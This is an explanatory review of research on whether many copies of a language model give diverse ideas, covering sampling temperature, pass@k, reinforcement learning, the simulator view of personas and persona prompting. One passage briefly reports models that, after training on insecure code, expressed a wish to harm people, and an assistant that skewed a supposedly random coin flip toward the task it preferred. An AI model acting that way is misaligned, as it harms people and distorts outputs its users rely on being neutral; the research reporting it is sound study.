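An older study found the same weak effect. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model write 100 stories at each of seven temperatures between almost 0 and 2. The prompt was always "Write a story", and the model chose among the 50 most likely tokens. The embeddings of the stories from high and low temperatures overlapped heavily. A higher temperature made unusual stories more likely to appear in a small sample, but it did not produce stories in a new region of the embedding space. In addition, 36 readers rated a smaller set of stories on five-point scales. For each increase of 1 in temperature, they rated the stories about 0.3 points more novel and about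 0.24 points harder to follow. This is limited evidence because it comes from one old model and one prompt, but it agrees with the later result on fitness products.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured originality more directly by using OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They calculated the share of short word sequences in its output that never appeared in that text. As temperature increased from 0.5 to 2.0, this share kept rising, but quality, as graded by GPT-4o, eventually fell. A score combining the two rose and then fell, peaking at different temperatures for story endings, lines of poetry and practical puzzles. A new five-word sequence is not necessarily a new idea, so even the score's initial rise may largely reflect new wording.

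A higher temperature might at least make copies fail on different questions. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 100 multiple-choice questions, with ten attempts at each, and found no significant change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, although the wording varied more as the temperature rose. Above 1.0 they tested only GPT-3.5, whose accuracy dropped quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text was incoherent.

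For copies, accuracy on individual questions matters more than the average. In Renze and Guven's data it clustered near 0 and near 1, so the ten attempts at a question tended to be nearly all wrong or nearly all right. This pattern produces a high error correlation. The average can stay steady while results on single questions change. Renze and Guven found such changes on two of ten larger exams, but they attribute them to the difference between temperature 0, where all ten attempts agree, and every other setting.

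Operators cannot adjust the temperature of some current models. Deng and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, has no such setting. Its copies still sample at random, but nobody outside the company can choose how flat the probabilities are.

### What do more samples bring?

An operator can also draw more samples without flattening the probabilities. In 2024, researchers had a language model write 4,000 short ideas for research projects on each of several topics. A program then discarded every idea whose embedding had a similarity above 0.8 to that of any earlier idea. About 200 of every 4,000 ideas remained. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas than the last, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off.

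The exact figure depends heavily on the cutoff, and a higher one would have left more than 200 ideas. A score above 0.8 doesn't prove that two ideas are the same, and ideas late in the series had thousands of earlier ones they could resemble. The number of distinct ideas also levels off somewhat in any large pool, including a human one. Still, the filter discarded nineteen ideas in twenty, so it would have to be very wrong for all 4,000 to be different proposals.

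A more recent experiment had more encouraging results. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, took 200 ideas by students for products that college students might buy for less than $50, and looked for the closest match to each in a pool of ideas from GPT-4o. The average distance to the closest match (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.546 with 100 ideas in the pool and 0.478 with 1,000, where it was still falling. They conclude that larger pools approach human coverage of the idea space.

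That reading is generous, because ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only an eighth. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711. Adding ideas to a pool can never increase the distance to the closest match, and the distance tends to fall slowly even if most of the additions are near-duplicates. So this result is consistent with finding only 200 distinct ideas in 4,000, since a model can keep producing a few new ideas while nearly everything it writes repeats an earlier one.

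For anyone planning to run many copies, the study's most important result is that GPT-4o's ideas were less diverse when each came from a separate session than when one session wrote 100. Terwiesch and colleagues scored the diversity of a set as 1 minus the average similarity between its ideas. Sessions that wrote 100 ideas at a time scored 0.679, compared with 0.773 for the students. Using a separate session for each idea scored 0.452, the lowest of all the strategies they tried. A copy that writes a long list has its earlier ideas in its context and can avoid repeating them. Separate copies can't see each other's ideas, so each tends to produce the model's most likely ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had a smaller effect, increasing the score from 0.618 to 0.679.

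The kind of randomness also mattered. Putting a random Shakespeare sonnet in each prompt raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.679 to 0.686. Giving each session a random design constraint, such as requiring the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope, raised it to 0.735. A sonnet also changes the context, but it doesn't affect which products would be suitable.

Pooling ideas from different companies' models came closest to the students' score. An equal mix of ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.763, and the difference from the human score could be due to chance. The mix scored clearly higher than the average of its four members, about 0.736, but it was barely more varied than the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.756 by itself. Pooling is therefore useful mainly to someone who doesn't know in advance which model gives the most varied ideas,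 and it doesn't help someone who has only one model to copy. The choice of model made a large difference. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.495 because a very large number of its products were desk organisers.

These scores rely on embeddings, which reflect wording as well as content, so language models could score as less diverse than students partly because they write more uniformly. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by having a model rephrase all the ideas from the students and from GPT-4, an older model. Between 80% and 90% of the gap in diversity remained, so most of it came from the content of the ideas.

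It is less clear how much the missing variety matters. When potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product, GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to be in the top tenth. The more a student's idea differed from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy it, so the kinds of ideas the model missed were poor ones on average. This is more reassuring for a company that wants a saleable product than for research, where one excellent idea of a neglected kind can be worth more than all the average ones and cannot be found by surveying customers.

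### When a program can check the answers

Repeated sampling is most useful on problems where a wrong attempt costs little and a program can recognise a right one, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Researchers measure the benefit with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

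1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives an example of how steeply it depends on p. A problem that one attempt in a hundred solves has a 92% chance of falling to at least one of 256 attempts. If only one attempt in ten thousand solves it, the chance is 2.5%.

Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance on the other half. A single copy solves 25% of the set on average. At least one of two copies solves 37.5%, at least one of ten solves 49.95%, and adding more copies can't raise the figure above 50%. If a second model has a 0.25 chance on every problem, a single copy also solves 25% on average, but ten copies together solve about 94%. One copy's average score therefore doesn't determine how much nine more copies will add.

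The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so unless the program cuts off unlikely tokens, repeated sampling will eventually produce any solution. But if a proof needs ten unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of 1%, the chance of all ten is one in a hundred billion billion. Every forecast of the number of AI copies is far too low to make sampling a worthwhile way to find such a proof.

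Repeated sampling is also limited by how well the correct attempt can be identified. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, even if all the others are wrong. The right attempt is easy to pick out when it is a program with tests or a proof in a formal language. But if the attempts are proposals for which research direction to follow, someone has to judge between 256 candidates, and a majority vote among the copies may only confirm a shared mistake.

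### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of solutions?

Developers now train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This raises pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that the trained model solved more problems on the first try, but that the model it started from had overtaken it by 256 attempts per problem. Many researchers took this to mean that reinforcement learning only makes a model concentrate on solutions it could already find.

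*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such a loss. It treats the training as a change in how often a model uses each of several strategies shared across problems. Once each strategy works on some problems and fails on others, any change that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

Suppose algebra always solves 60% of the problems in a set, geometry always solves the other 40%, and a model picks between them at random without regard to the problem. If it picks each method half the time, pass@1 is 50% and pass@10 is 99.9%. If training makes it pick algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 58%, but pass@10 falls to about 86%, because ten attempts at a geometry problem will often all use algebra. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would turn probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, but it would also flatten the choice of every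 other token in the proof, including those where only one token is right. The example assumes the model cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart. A model that learns to recognise a geometry problem can improve on both kinds at once.

The experimental evidence for a loss is weaker than the early graphs suggested. Chen Yang reanalysed nine publicly available models and found that only one narrowly met a proper statistical test for falling behind at large k, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. Much of the difficulty came from the limit on the length of each attempt. Models tend to write longer answers before reinforcement learning, and an answer that reaches the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, the starting model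 never overtook the trained one at this limit, but it did when the limit was four times as long.

In a cleaner test with the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their starting models, at between about 10 and 60 attempts per problem. Two with 7 billion parameters showed no convincing loss. Yang also trained a small model with four versions of reinforcement learning and measured up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four resulting models fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained to imitate example solutions stayed ahead of it.

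One starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average, the training helped with hard problems. The trained model's whole loss at large k, where each problem gets many attempts, came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the starting model sometimes solved and the trained model never did. On these, nearly every attempt ended normally and reached the same wrong answer, which was often the starting model's most common mistake. Even when Yang gave the trained model up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it still got most of these problems wrong. A thousand copies of such a model, each run with a different random seed, would nearly all give the same wrong answer to such a problem.

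Even where reinforcement learning does no harm, it may add few problems to those a model can solve. Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting points, all of which could already reason at length, on physics and maths problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems that the starting model sometimes solved. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Eight failures are weak evidence that an ability is new, since a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries would usually fail all eight. When Yang resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% of those apparent wins held up.

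There are exceptions, such as the model in *AuXSpec* (2026), which writes formal specifications (precise statements of what a program must do). With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of the test set before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The trained version solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed one that the earlier version solved. With only eight attempts, the trained version solved 88.2%, more than the earlier version did with 256. The gap between the two was still narrowing at 256 attempts, partly because the trained version had so few problems left to solve. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which long reinforcement learning widened a model's range most where the model had started out weak. Formal specifications may be such a case, whereas models have already had much practice at competition maths.

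## Does a model trained on many authors contain many perspectives?

Unlike changing the temperature or the seed, changing the context can make an unlikely method the most likely one. How much this helps depends on what the model has learned. A base model learns from text by many authors, who disagree and work in different ways. If learning to predict them all means learning to imitate each of them, one model could produce many characters with different beliefs and habits. This is the simulator argument, which spread from AI-safety forums in 2022.

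### From predicting authors to producing characters

A base model is trained to predict the next token of existing text. Suppose a report on a new training method contains the words "The improvement is". An enthusiast might continue with "dramatic" and a cautious statistician with "within the noise". A network that uses earlier sentences to infer what kind of author is writing would predict both continuations better than one that ignores the author and has to split its probability between them. Training therefore favours networks that can infer an author's beliefs, knowledge and habits from the context and predict how such a person would continue.

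After training, a user can run this process in the other direction. If the user supplies an opening that only a statistician would write, the likeliest continuation is one that a statistician would write too. In symbols, the probability of a text is a mixture over possible authors a:

P(text | context) = Σₐ P(a | context) · P(text | a, context)

The first factor is the chance that this author wrote the context, and the second is the chance that this author would continue it with this text.

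In the example of the slow training run, suppose only two kinds of people would answer the engineer. Generalists make up 90% of them and suggest a timing profile first 5% of the time. Performance specialists make up the other 10% and suggest it first 90% of the time. The chance that an answer suggests a profile first is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 13.5%. Now suppose the answer already contains the sentence "I never change code before I have seen where the time goes", which a specialist is 25 times as likely to write as a generalist. That sentence raises the probability that the writer is a specialist from 10% to about 74%, and the chance of a profile from 13.5% to about 68%.

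*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) calls the network and its sampling procedure a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. The paper compares a chatbot to an improvising actor who starts with no fixed part and settles into one as the scene goes on. At any moment the chatbot maintains a "superposition" of characters, a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far.

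They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot hasn't recorded an object and only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. Copies of a model that start from the same short context can become different characters in the same way, because each copy's first sentences narrow down who could be writing the rest.

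The formula isn't evidence for any of this. Anyone can describe a large collection of human writing as a mixture over its authors, because many people wrote it. It is still unclear how closely a network approximates that mixture, or whether it represents individual authors at all. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters internally.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reviews evidence that a model trained on many authors contains many perspectives. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside language models that appear when the model processes text about sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. When they add one of these patterns artificially, the chatbot's own answers take on the same trait. This is good evidence that models represent character traits and use them when writing. But sarcasm is a way of speaking,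 and a research team needs characters that use different methods.

### What post-training does to the mixture

Almost everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one, and post-training may have removed most of the variety. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that a base model can simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. In the formula, P(a | context) becomes very high for the Assistant in nearly every conversation.

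Their account, in which each training example counts as evidence about who is writing, explains some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, though neither kind of training mentioned these topics. On this account, the results make sense because someone who hides security flaws in code is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses nineteenth-century bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

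If post-training mainly selects a character, the other characters should still be in the weights, and there is some evidence that they are. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text instead of writing a poem, as if the request were a line in a data file, much as a base model might.

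But the Assistant also influences text that is supposed to come from someone else. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message announcing a coin flip, with heads leading to a harmless probability puzzle and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred as an assistant, while its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. An operator who asks such a model for a different character may therefore get one with some of the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely their account explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

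Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, measured how much variety is lost. They use the same mixture formula, and argue that base models approximate it while assistants do not. They compared Llama, Mistral and Qwen base models with their post-trained versions. Each model read the beginning of a real conversation and wrote eight versions of one participant's next message.

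The researchers measured the variety of each set of eight messages with the Vendi score, which uses embeddings to estimate how many entirely different texts would be as varied as the set. Scores range from about 1 for eight near-identical messages to 8 for eight unrelated ones. This differs from the effective number used earlier, which concerns mistakes. The table gives the range of average scores across models.

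| Conversations | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Qwen3 after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads | 6.2–6.5 | 4.1–5.1 | 3.3–3.5 |
| Chats with AI (WildChat) | 6.0–6.1 | 4.0–5.5 | 3.3–3.4 |
| Chats with AI (LMSYS) | 6.2–6.4 | 3.7–5.3 | 3.2–3.4 |
| Booking and travel information (MultiWOZ) | 4.9–5.1 | 2.5–3.9 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Planning a day out (DialOp) | 6.3–6.5 | 3.3–4.8 | 2.4 |

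Every post-trained model scored lower than its base model on every set of conversations. The two Qwen3 models, which are reasoning models, dropped the most.

Variety alone could be noise, since off-topic messages also raise the variety score. Kang and colleagues therefore also used MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a model's messages and people's messages cover the same regions of embedding space. On Reddit, the base models scored about 0.96 and the post-trained models between 0.41 and 0.90, so the base models' variety there looked much like people's. Base models matched people less closely in the two datasets where people had a task to complete, scoring between 0.46 and 0.71. In the booking conversations, two instruction-tuned Qwen models came slightly closer to people than their base versions did.

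In the planning conversations, the model had to play a person with a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating, and post-trained models brought up these wishes too readily. When the other speaker opened with a greeting, the real person and the base model just returned it, but the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people. They apparently treated the list as instructions to carry out, which is useful in an assistant but makes it worse at imitating most people.

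Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because the base models were given only the conversation, while the post-trained models were also given an instruction to continue it as the user. Chat messages are also very different from research. Ten replies to a Reddit comment can all differ without any of them being wrong, but a slow training run has a limited number of possible causes. The results show that post-training makes one model's conversation much less varied. Together with the finding that preference training makes copies' errors more alike, they suggest that an operator who simply samples from an assistant draws on a small part of the mixture.

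One possible remedy is to let a base model do the writing. In what Kang and colleagues call a tandem model, a base model writes several candidate messages and a post-trained model picks one but can't change it. On Reddit, these tandems scored 5.4 and 5.6 for variety, compared with 3.1 when the post-trained Qwen3 model also wrote the candidates. Most of the variety therefore survives when the post-trained model only chooses among candidates. This approach hasn't been tested on research plans, and base models are much less reliable at long tasks.

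### Different voices with the same blind spots

Even if an operator could call up any character at will, the same weights would calculate P(text | a, context) for every author a. Every character therefore lacks any fact that the weights don't contain, and none can carry out a calculation that the network can't.

Different characters produced by one model can share its factual errors. Marks and colleagues explain why chatbots make mistakes that few people would, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, by comparing the network to a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C. The novelist's chemists, cooks and engineers may have nothing else in common, but they will all get the boiling point wrong. Shanahan and colleagues give an example with dates. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, a character who is supposed to be well informed will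 say that France are the champions. A fanatical supporter and a bored statistician would both say so.

Characters can make different errors, mostly because some leave out things the network has learned. Kang and colleagues report, however, that both base models and assistants struggle to "unknow" things when they play someone with little education. Base models reproduce many typical human errors and faulty methods, though usually less often than people do. Characters who know less than the network could help a teacher prepare for a class, but they are of little use to a research team looking for an error in its best plan.

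The objection is weaker when the problem is a neglected method. In the slow training run, the weights of all ten copies contained the knowledge needed to suggest a timing profile, but none of the copies suggested one. Two engineers who learned from the same textbooks can still choose different tools. Similarly, a character who habitually measures before changing anything would find the idle chips without knowing more than the other characters. So a change of character may well uncover an approach that the default character overlooks, but it can't supply missing knowledge and is unlikely to correct a false belief present throughout the network.

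The error correlations reported earlier don't show which kind of blind spot is more common, because nearly all the copies in those tests answered as the same default character. The Llama base model is a partial exception, since its mixture should have been largely intact. But some of its correlation of 0.36 may come from misconceptions that the training authors shared.

### Writing like a discoverer

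A further objection is that predicting how an original thinker writes is different from making discoveries the way that thinker does. A physicist may spend three years on approaches that fail and then publish ten pages on the one that worked, and the training text contains only those ten pages. Kang and colleagues similarly note that text records what people say about their actions, but not the actions themselves.

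Training adds to the problem because it scores a model on every token, and most tokens in a paper are routine. If the decisive idea takes up 20 tokens of a 10,000-token paper, a model that misses those 20 but predicts the rest well still gets an excellent score. Training therefore pushes the model much harder to learn how such a paper reads than how anyone could have had the idea.

Sometimes a model can predict a text accurately only by solving the problem in it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a page that starts with "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. A model that has learned only the style of arithmetic textbooks will get the digits wrong, so training favours one that can multiply. The same applies to the next line of a proof, as long as the network is capable of working it out. For steps that hardly any human has managed, there are few examples to learn from,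 and the model may be able to do no better than imitate the style.

Defenders of the simulator argument can also reply that a model can hold more methods than any one person without containing an Einstein. Shanahan and colleagues note that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its characters. This is true almost by definition and doesn't make any single character cleverer, but it does matter for breadth. A person has time to master one or two fields, and researchers in one field sometimes struggle for years with a problem that a routine method from another would solve. For example, a merely competent statistician may be able to rescue a biologist's experiment. On this view, the mixture's main contribution to research would be a very wide range of ordinary expertise, available to every copy.

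Reinforcement learning provides another reply, because it rewards results and doesn't require imitation. Marks and colleagues point out that networks that started from random weights reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning adds to a language model. Marks and colleagues cite work by Donoway and colleagues, in which small models seemed to acquire new abilities from hard chess puzzles, and by Guo and colleagues, in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers. Either way, whatever a model discovers through reinforcement learning goes into the shared weights, so it improves every copy without making the copies differ.

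### Several perspectives in one chain of thought

A reasoning model works through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering. Kim, Lai and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that these chains often read like a debate between several people. If so, post-training doesn't always reduce a model to a single voice.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, worked through 8,262 problems in maths, science, logic and following instructions. For comparison, so did instruction-tuned models built from the same base models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read every chain of thought and counted the questions that the text goes on to answer, shifts to a new perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. It also estimated how many perspectives each chain contained, the personality and expertise of each, and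 which one produced each word.

After adjusting for the problem and text length, Kim and colleagues found questions and answers in DeepSeek-R1's chains 34.5 percentage points more often than in those of its instruction-tuned counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Shifts of perspective were 21.3 points more common. Both differences were larger for QwQ-32B. In a hard chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's chain included an objection to an earlier step ("But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene"), while DeepSeek-V3 reached a wrong answer without any such objection. When the task was to rewrite a sentence, Gemini identified seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's chain and only one in DeepSeek-V3's. The seven included one that proposed phrases and one that checked whether they kept the original meaning.

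To check Gemini's counts, the researchers tested it on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true number at 0.86. This supports its counts for texts with several speakers. But one person thinking aloud might also write "Wait, that can't be right" every few lines, and because every debate had at least two speakers, the check can't show whether Gemini would count that person as one speaker.

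Kim and colleagues also tested whether making a model more conversational helped it solve more problems. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, they found an internal pattern that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in dialogue. They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common.

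So did checking intermediate results and abandoning failed approaches. The gain may therefore come from the checking, and the appearance of a second speaker may be a by-product. When Kim and colleagues strengthened other, randomly chosen conversational patterns, accuracy improved by only about 4 percentage points more than with non-conversational ones. That suggests most of the large gain came from something specific to expressions of surprise.

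In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a base model with 3 billion parameters on similar puzzles. Conversational behaviour increased even though they rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They then compared models first trained on example dialogues with models first trained on single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version of a Qwen model solved about 38% of the puzzles and the single-voice version 28%. The gap was wider for a Llama model, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. An internal debate seems to help small models learn, at least on simple tasks.

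None of this shows that copies differ from one another. If every copy of DeepSeek-R1 simulates the same debate and reaches the same conclusion, a thousand copies will all give the same answer, however many voices each one simulates. Kim and colleagues did not compare different chains of thought for the same problem. Kang and colleagues removed any chain of thought before comparing messages, and found that the models trained for reasoning produced the most similar ones. The two studies used different models and very different tasks, but their results are compatible. Training a model to reason may lead each copy to consider more alternatives while making its choice among them more predictable.

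### What the argument predicts

The earlier division of errors into shared and individual parts makes the dispute measurable. Suppose copies that all answer as the default character have a shared error with variance 0.7 and individual errors with variance 0.3. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.7, and a group of any size is worth at most about 1.43 independent copies. If 0.2 of the shared variance comes from the default character and 0.5 from the network, giving each copy a different character should lower the correlation to 0.5 and raise the limit to 2, as long as the total error stays the same. If all 0.7 comes from the network, the correlation will stay the same, however different the answers sound. Experimenters should compare groups with similar accuracy, since guessing also lowers the correlation.

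The benefit should also depend on the problem. Different characters should help most when the solution needs a method the network can use but the default character rarely tries, and very little when it needs a fact that the training text lacked. If varied characters helped equally with both kinds, something other than the mixture would have to explain the benefit.

How an operator describes a character should matter too. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits a vast number of people, so two copies given the same list will fill in the rest differently. This adds variety in a base model, but a model trained as an assistant may fill most of the gaps with its default character, and a label such as "sceptical statistician" would then change its tone more than its method. A long life story, or several pages written by a real statistician, should move the model further from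 its default than the label does. If models have learned how great discoverers write but not how they make discoveries, telling a copy which of Einstein's methods to try should help more than telling it that it is Einstein.

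## Do persona prompts change what a copy thinks or only how it sounds?

If a model can produce many characters, a persona prompt is the easiest way to elicit one. It can be as short as "You are an elementary school teacher." An operator can give every copy the same persona or give each copy a different one.

Using the same persona throughout adds little variety. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for cheap products for college students. With a plain request, the ideas in a list of 100 had an average embedding similarity of 0.377. Telling the model to think like Steve Jobs lowered this only to 0.368, compared with 0.243 for students' ideas. Because the same persona applied to the whole list, it could shift all the ideas in some direction without making them differ more from one another. Changing the procedure worked much better.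 When the model first listed 100 short ideas, then revised them to be bolder and more different, and only then wrote the descriptions, the average similarity fell to 0.255, close to the students' figure.

Later experiments gave each copy its own persona and found larger effects.

### One sentence about a job

Companies that sell simulated focus groups often give their simulated people longer biographies and more elaborate ways of interacting at the same time, so nobody can tell which change made the answers more varied. Yao (2026) varied the two separately in *More Is Not More*, testing seven chat models from seven companies on 100 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot about subjects such as social norms, religion and AI ethics.

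The personas had five depths. The first only told the model to be a helpful assistant. The second gave an occupation in one sentence. The third added a name, age, race, gender and location. The fourth added education, income, marital status, religion and politics, bringing the total to about 60 words. The fifth added a life story of roughly 150 words. The same twenty people appeared at every depth except the first. A copy either answered a question once, answered it and then responded to two neutral follow-ups such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?", or joined a group of five that discussed the question over three rounds.

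Yao compared the opinions within the answers, because a chatty teacher and a formal accountant can express the same opinion in very different words. A language model first broke each answer into one-sentence opinions that someone could agree or disagree with, leaving out facts, practical advice and remarks about the persona. One such opinion was that people often misread assertiveness as aggression. Human annotators checked 398 samples and judged 98.2% of the extracted opinions correct. Yao then measured the average embedding distance between opinions.

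This removes most differences in tone, but not differences in subject. A teacher and a manager might both believe that people should admit their mistakes, one with classrooms in mind and the other with offices. The measure would count these as somewhat different opinions.

The one-sentence occupation persona made opinions more varied on every model, and on at least 81 of the 100 questions for each model if there were no ties. On most models, it also produced most of the gain that the longest persona did. When each copy answered once, the longest persona increased the average distance between opinions by only 13.6%.

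Adding more detail to the occupation did little to vary opinions and sometimes made them less varied. On three models, including Gemini and Kimi, opinions were less varied when the prompt added a name, age, race, gender and location than when it gave the occupation alone. Adding education, income, religion and the rest changed the average distance by only 0.004. Adding the life story then made opinions somewhat more varied on all seven models. Human annotators compared 42 pairs of answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. They judged the answer with the demographic details to be broader 28.6% of the time and the occupation-only answer to be broader 38.1% of the time, but this difference could be due to chance.

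Yao suggests that an occupation is linked to many kinds of text, whereas a demographic profile pushes the model towards a stereotype. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also added several details at once, so it can't show which of them reduced the variety.

Giving each copy an occupation increased variety more than four simpler changes did. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, mentioning demographic categories, and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 all had negligible effects. Giving each copy one of five personality descriptions, such as "creative and spontaneous" or "analytical and cautious", clearly helped, but the occupation increased variety about 2.5 times as much.

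One plausible reason is that all twenty copies received the same instruction to consider diverse perspectives, while the personality descriptions came in five versions and the occupations in twenty. A shared instruction may broaden each answer, but it doesn't steer the copies toward different answers. Varying the prompts also has little effect when the differences are irrelevant to the question, as with the random Shakespeare sonnets.

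Adding more personas helped more than writing longer descriptions of them. When Yao split the twenty personas into four groups of five, between 59% and 82% of the opinion categories in one group had no close match in another. Some of that mismatch is noise, because about 30% of categories had no match even when the opinions from copies without personas were randomly split in half.

For equal numbers of opinions, the longest persona increased the number of categories by 46% when copies answered once and by 82% when they answered follow-up questions, but by only 15% in group discussions. Copies in a discussion read one another's answers, which seems to have removed much of the variety the personas added. After allowing for noise, about half the categories from discussions were absent from follow-up questions, and vice versa, so an operator who wants the widest range of opinions should use both.

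Yao had no human answers to the same questions, so the results show that personas spread opinions more widely than a plain prompt does, but not that twenty personas disagree as much as twenty people would. Implausible opinions could also increase the measured spread, since an absurd opinion lies far from all the others.

### Ordinary people and famous founders

Deng and colleagues, who ran the temperature test on fitness products described earlier, did compare copies with people. They also offer an explanation for why copies need personas. Each person starts from a small and unusual part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher who has to invent a fitness product might think of an app that plans hikes around seasonal migration, while a programmer who prefers to sit still might think of a workout game. Training merges the writing of all these people into one probability distribution, and preference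 training merges the tastes of many raters into one standard, so every copy tends to start from the same typical ideas.

This account gives merging a larger role than the simulator argument does, but both imply that a suitable prompt can move a copy away from the centre. If a persona is only a cue that changes where the copy starts, it shouldn't matter whether the person it describes is creative. Deng and colleagues predicted that personas of ordinary people would work better than those of famous innovators, because texts often mention the innovators together and the model may associate them with similar ideas.

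To test this, the researchers gave each of 99 copies of GPT-4o a different fitness entrepreneur as a persona, such as Chip Wilson, who built the yoga-clothing brand Lululemon. Another 99 copies received random characters from a public collection, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and a new software engineer. Every copy proposed ten products. In a further condition, copies without personas drafted ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expanded them, a procedure like the one that had worked for GPT-4. The researchers also repeated the experiment with two newer models.

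The table shows how many different combinations of fitness goal, psychological need and product form appeared in each set of up to 990 ideas. The 99 people's ideas covered 208 combinations. The figure of 209 in the temperature comparison came from a separate run of the classifier.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| No persona, titles revised first | 162 | 144 | 135 |
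| Fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary people | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary people, titles revised first | 264 | 263 | 274 |

With either kind of persona, the number of combinations nearly doubled or more than doubled. The classifier sorted ideas by their content, so a change of tone can't explain the increase.

The comparison between ordinary people and entrepreneurs is less clear, because the two sets differ in more than fame. All the entrepreneurs worked in fitness, while the ordinary characters came from a wide range of backgrounds. Ninety-nine famous people from 99 fields might have done just as well as the ordinary characters. The advantage of ordinary people was also smaller on the newer models, falling from 44 combinations on GPT-4o to 26 on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it could be due to chance, and 19 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

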